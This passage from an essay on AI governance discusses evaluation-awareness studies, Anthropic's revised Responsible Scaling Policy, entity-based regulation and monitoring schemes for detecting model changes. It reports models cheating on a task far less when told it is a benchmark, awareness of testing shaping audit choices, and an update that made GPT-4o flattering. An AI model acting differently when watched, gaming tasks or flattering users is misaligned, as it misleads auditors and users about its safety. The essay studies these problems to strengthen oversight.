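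One small experiment suggests that an update can make a model's behaviour depend more on whether it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Fable model a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the instructions included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. But if it holds more widely, a test that measured the old version accurately would make the new one look much more honest than it is.

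The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

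These two studies suggest that how far a test overstates or understates safety depends on the model and on what it infers about the test, so auditors could not correct every result by the same amount. Developers do not always report the effect. Anthropic's investigators concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by its Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of their audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

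Realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It labelled almost all of the traditional tests as tests. Inspectors had a similar problem at Poly Implant Prothèse, which switched to the approved gel before each audit. Its staff did this deliberately, but a model can mislead an auditor even if everyone at the developer is honest.

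### Anthropic's rewritten framework

Developers can also change the rules auditors use to judge them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this unilateral commitment. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's safety goals are now public but not binding, and it grades its own progress towards them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts review the report in certain circumstances.

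Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

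The point about testing is persuasive, and any outside auditor who had to apply such thresholds would face the same problem. The argument about competitors is understandable too, but a boiler repair company that finds the NBIC too expensive cannot replace it with a list of goals. If a safety rule works only when every competitor follows it, someone has to make it binding on all of them. According to Lawfare, federal officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation that could do this. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to a government supervisor and the courts. The danger, as with ASME's committees before the Hydrolevel case, is that the industry would use the organisation to protect itself.

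After the February rewrite, Anthropic issued three more versions in April and May, and a fourth took effect on July 8. An auditor checking the company's compliance throughout 2026 would have to apply six versions.

Anthropic has strengthened its policy in some revisions and relaxed it in others. Since April, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also reduced the range of insiders they had to stop.

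Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these changes, usually with a marked-up copy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can see that the standard has changed, but they have no power to prevent it.

### The argument for regulating the company

If models and the software around them change so often, regulators could focus on the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, where they compare drug makers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug itself because, once it has left the factory, its maker's actions rarely make it more dangerous. They supervise banks because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

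They think frontier developers are more like banks. They say "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends largely on the systems and processes around it. A company may also create dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. For example, it might have a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Or a spy might steal the company's training methods without touching a model.

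Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they discover. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether the decision concerned a new model or an update to an old one.

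The April update is a difficult case for this proposal. OpenAI had a release process with several kinds of checks and apparently followed it, so an auditor who only compared its conduct with its procedures would have found little wrong. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle, so it would have had no reason to report a major decision. The proposal would have replaced the problem of defining a new model with the problem of recognising an important change.

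Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest requiring developers to maintain an up-to-date, public specification for every model they offer. OpenAI already had one, and the updated GPT-4o's behaviour violated it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The two authors are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and they do not want company regulation to replace every other kind. But a change that made a model much better at hacking could go unnoticed in the same way if nobody had thought to test for it. They also concede that they have no very good answer to the danger from smaller companies, whose models may eventually become capable enough to cause great harm.

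A certified process helps only if it detects harmful changes. Suppose two developers each make one harmful change a year. If the first catches 90% of them before release and the second catches 20%, the first releases a harmful change about once every ten years and the second in about four years out of five. Both developers could have complete records and conscientious staff. To tell them apart, an auditor could put a deliberately faulty model, such as one trained to flatter, into each developer's release process and see whether anyone stops it. The auditor would need to vary the fault, because a developer can easily prepare for one it expects.

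Certifying the company would help more with what happens after a release. OpenAI had kept the old version of GPT-4o, watched how people used the new one, and took about a day to switch back. An auditor can check in advance that a developer can do all this and that someone has the authority to order it. However, switching back cannot undo a decision that a user already made on bad advice.

### Monitoring, triggers and shorter certificates

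An outside body could check for unannounced changes by asking a model the same 1,000 questions every day. If 1% of the answers were normally flattering, it would expect about 10 flattering answers a day, give or take 3. A jump to 30 would almost certainly mean something had changed. In April 2025 this might have given a warning a day or two before OpenAI acted. But the body would have to be looking for flattery and disguise its questions so that neither the developer nor the model recognised them.

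Outsiders can also run a version of OpenAI's simulation without the company's private data. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent conversations. That is accurate enough to reveal a large change, if the developer gives outsiders access to the new model before release.

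Continuous monitoring mostly detects harm that has already begun, whereas a re-assessment trigger can require a check before release. Regulators could list the changes that require re-assessment, as ASME does for welding. The list might include a new reward signal, a new tool, a weaker filter and a relaxed threshold in the framework. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had to get the April update assessed, however subtle it expected the effects to be. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification focuses on deployment and might not have covered the update.

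Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. A list of changes that trigger an assessment largely avoids this problem, because a developer knows it has added a reward signal whether or not it tests the result. The assessment should cover the combined update, since the fault in GPT-4o seems to have come from several changes together, and this would also take less work than assessing every small adjustment. A serious objection from an expert tester could also trigger an assessment, with someone outside the product team deciding whether the release goes ahead.

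Shortening the certificate's term would do less to control changes to models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, a developer would release about 15 during the three-year term of an R Certificate, and two or three during a six-month term. Even if certificates had to be renewed every week, the April update could have been released and withdrawn between renewals, because it lasted only about five days.

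Short terms work better for things that change over months, such as a developer's staff and its framework. A one-year certificate could name the version of the framework the auditors examined, and lapse if the developer weakened that framework without the certifier's consent. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause, but it would have had to persuade the certifier first or lose the certificate.
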